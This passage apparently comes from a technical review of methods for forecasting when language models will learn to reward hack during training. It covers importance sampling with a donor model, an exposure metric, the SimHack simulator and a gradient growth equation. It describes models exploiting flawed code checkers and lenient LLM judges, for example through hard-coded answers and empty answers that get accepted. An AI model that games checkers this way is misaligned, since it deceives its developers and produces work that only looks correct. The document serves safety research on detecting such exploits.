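The non-profit research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacking in 2026. It used coding problems whose checkers each had a known flaw, and each problem included a hint sufficient to exploit that flaw. The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on 14 kinds of exploit and tracked its behaviour on 10 others across checkpoints.

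For the proposal, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on solutions that used the 10 test exploits and contained no reasoning. When the donor reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led to an exploit. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model under study and let it finish. If the result was an exploit, they weighted it by the opening's probability under the studied model divided by its probability under the donor.

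The donor began as a copy of the model under study, so its reasoning was fairly natural text for that model. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor's reasoning had an average log-probability of −15.8 and led to exploits 4.1 per cent of the time. Openings that an unrelated language model wrote on request averaged −28.8 and led to exploits 0.5 per cent of the time.

Even so, the early estimates were far too low. The table compares them with rates from direct sampling.

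| Checkpoint | Directly measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 44 | 6.6 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. In the running example, errors of that size would put the projected switch 0.92 to 2.30 units of β too late, even with the right slope. The slope was also wrong, since the estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the real rate rose by half. Noise in the weights pushed the last estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

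One possible reason is that the donor's openings led towards deliberate exploitation, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the flawed checker accepted. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass" and found none in 62.5 per cent of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7 per cent of 192 at checkpoint 44. PRIME's combined query score, which Beigi and colleagues found to be about 40 steps ahead of sustained exploitation, could also miss accidental exploits because it requires the model to explain how the exploit works.

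The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the trend's slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10 per cent of outputs. With data up to checkpoint 14, the slope separated the cases perfectly (AUC 1.00). The AUC was 0.82 with a donor from another model family and 0.52 with openings that an unrelated model wrote on request.

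This result rests on 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it did not. Eight of those ten came from control models trained on unrelated data, which are easy to distinguish from a model trained on exploits. The other two are a fairer test because they came from the exploit-trained model, as did the six in which the exploit emerged. A random ranking of that model's eight cases would have a 1 in 28 chance of putting those two at the bottom. The result is encouraging, but all eight cases depend on a single training run.

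That run also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, instead of reinforcement learning. The exploit rate rose because the researchers kept training the model on examples of exploits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can forecast exploits that a model discovers through reward. The donor also required examples of the same exploits it was used to predict.

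### Predicting the first exploit before training

Early in training, a policy can learn an exploit only if it produces it and the reward accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both factors in advance. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers, and tracked 14 known kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. They define

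exposure = 256 × (starting share of outputs) × (chance that the judge accepts one)

which is the expected number of rewarded exploits in a training step of 256 outputs. Exploitation took hold in 12 of 36 main runs, and each time the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in six of these runs, and the starting share alone in two. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the first exploit correctly in nine.

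The onset step was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, as expected from ordinary gradient ascent on a rare exploit. Lyu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that onset occurs after a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples. Each first exploit had received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset.

These exploits were not very rare when the main runs began, however, because Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to produce them more often. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 outputs fell into any of the 14 kinds. Every exploit that took hold in the main runs had a starting exposure of at least 1.92, which means that at least 0.75 per cent of outputs were rewarded exploits at the start of the run. Reading about 400 outputs would probably have revealed one. The method is therefore better at choosing between visible exploits than at finding hidden ones.

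The estimate also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with just two kinds of exploit added, the second later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first exploit dominated, only the second had an advantage over the average output.

### Simulating the whole run

Onset depends on more than the starting exploit rate. Deng and colleagues define onset as the point where half of outputs use the exploit. They found that the same starting model reached it at very different steps when they changed the order of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt or the learning rate. In one of their two coding environments, clear hard-coding of answers was at first much rarer than other wrong solutions that passed the visible tests, but it later became dominant.

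Their simulator, SimHack, therefore models the whole training recipe. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, an exploit or anything else. It starts from the log-odds of the first two outcomes against the third, measured on the untrained model, and adds an offset that changes during training. Each simulated step draws outputs from the current probabilities and weights them by reward relative to other outputs for the same prompt, as GRPO does. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule is

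new offset = old offset + learning rate × (A × old offset + b)

The term b pushes directly towards or away from an outcome, and A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened. Both depend on the outputs just drawn and on fitted values for how much each prompt influences every other. If A were zero and b constant, the log-odds would move in a straight line. SimHack is therefore a log-odds projection whose slope can change during training and differ between prompts.

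Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 of their 325 runs, all 10 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and used it to forecast onset for eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5 per cent and the correlation was 0.67.

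A simulator can predict better than real runs here because the median of five runs is noisy, while SimHack simulates each recipe 100 times. Part of SimHack's measured error comes from noise in the five runs used to check it. Even using the median of all ten runs as the forecast would have given an error of roughly 12 per cent, so SimHack's 11.3 per cent is about as good as this test can measure. SimHack was barely better than five real runs at predicting when the earliest fifth of runs would reach onset, and those early runs matter most to a developer choosing a safe stopping point.

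The forecasts were useful for planning. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, and in real training onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with these than with four standard orders. Putting easy problems first made onset earlier, possibly because honest solutions were then scarce later in the run. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Measuring the starting probabilities required about a million more outputs.

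SimHack needs a known exploit and a detector that labels every output. It also needs earlier runs in the same environment, on the same pool of prompts, to learn how exploitation spreads. It is most useful to a developer who has already seen an exploit take over but has not managed to remove it from the environment.

### When a known exploit will grow

Moya and colleagues derive the growth rate of an exploit from the gradients of training, for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let P be the fraction of outputs that the checker accepts, s the exploit's share of accepted outputs, and z the log-odds of s. For the exploit, honest and rejected outputs, let g_E, g_H and g_N be the gradients of each group's log-probability. Under exact gradient ascent,

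dz/dt = P(1−P) × [(g_E − g_H)·(g_H − g_N) + s × ‖g_E − g_H‖²]

The first term in the brackets is positive when teaching the model to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes it favour exploits over correct answers. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. The second term is never negative, and it grows with s if the gradients stay the same. An exploit becomes more likely relative to honest work exactly when the expression in the brackets is positive.

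For a rare exploit, the second term is close to zero, so whether the exploit grows depends on leakage. If leakage is negative, the exploit shrinks unless its share is above a threshold. In the simplest example, with one output of each type and a separate parameter for each, the exploit grows only if it is already more common than the correct answer, so a rare exploit would never take over. In a real network, the groups share parameters, so leakage can be positive and a rare exploit can grow.

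Growth of the exploit's share does not necessarily mean that true reward falls. Correct answers become rarer only when the loss from the shift towards exploits exceeds the gain from higher overall acceptance:

P × ds/dt > (1−s) × dP/dt

Both cases occurred in a small simulated task. When exploits initially made up half of accepted outputs, correctness fell throughout. With an initial share of 30 per cent, it rose and then fell, and with 10 per cent, it rose throughout.

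The language-model experiment also began with a common exploit. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the checker looked only at the last two. Training started from a mix of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent exploits and 40 per cent rejected answers. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 per cent were correct.

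These experiments show how an exploit takes over, but they don't show that anyone could forecast the takeover while the exploit is still rare. Forecasting with the growth equation would require enough labelled exploits to estimate g_E, and the forecast would hold only for the current policy, because the gradients change as training continues.

### What each method must know in advance

| Method | What a developer needs beforehand | Can it reveal an unknown exploit? |
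|---|---|---|
| Reward variance or two peaks | How honest scores normally change during training | Yes, if it scores differently from honest work |
| Disagreement among reward models | Models with different errors, and their usual disagreement on honest outputs | Yes, if the models do not share the error |
| Probes or direct queries | Examples of exploits, or of a related concept such as cheating | Sometimes, if the model represents it in a similar way |
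| Log-odds projection | A detector with a known rate of false flags | No |
| Importance sampling | A detector and a proposal that exploits in the same ways as the policy | Only variants that the detector recognises |
| Exposure | A list of possible exploits and how often the judge accepts each | No |
| SimHack | A detector and earlier runs in which the exploit spread | No |
| Growth equation | Correctness labels for a sample of accepted outputs | Yes, if the person labelling them notices the error |

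The four indicators can warn of an exploit that nobody has described, but they give little idea of how much time is left before the switch. Most of the direct methods can estimate that time, or at least the order in which exploits will appear, but only for exploits a developer can already recognise.

A developer could therefore use the two kinds of method in sequence. In the running example, a developer who read 1,000 outputs at β ≈ 1.60 would probably find the exploit. An accurate detector, built next and run on 10,000 outputs, would find about 30 examples of it. From their share and average reward, the developer would estimate that the switch happens at β = 2.76, which is 1.16 units away, with a standard error of 0.06. Unless training paused, β would keep rising while the detector was being built, so the developer would have less warning than that.
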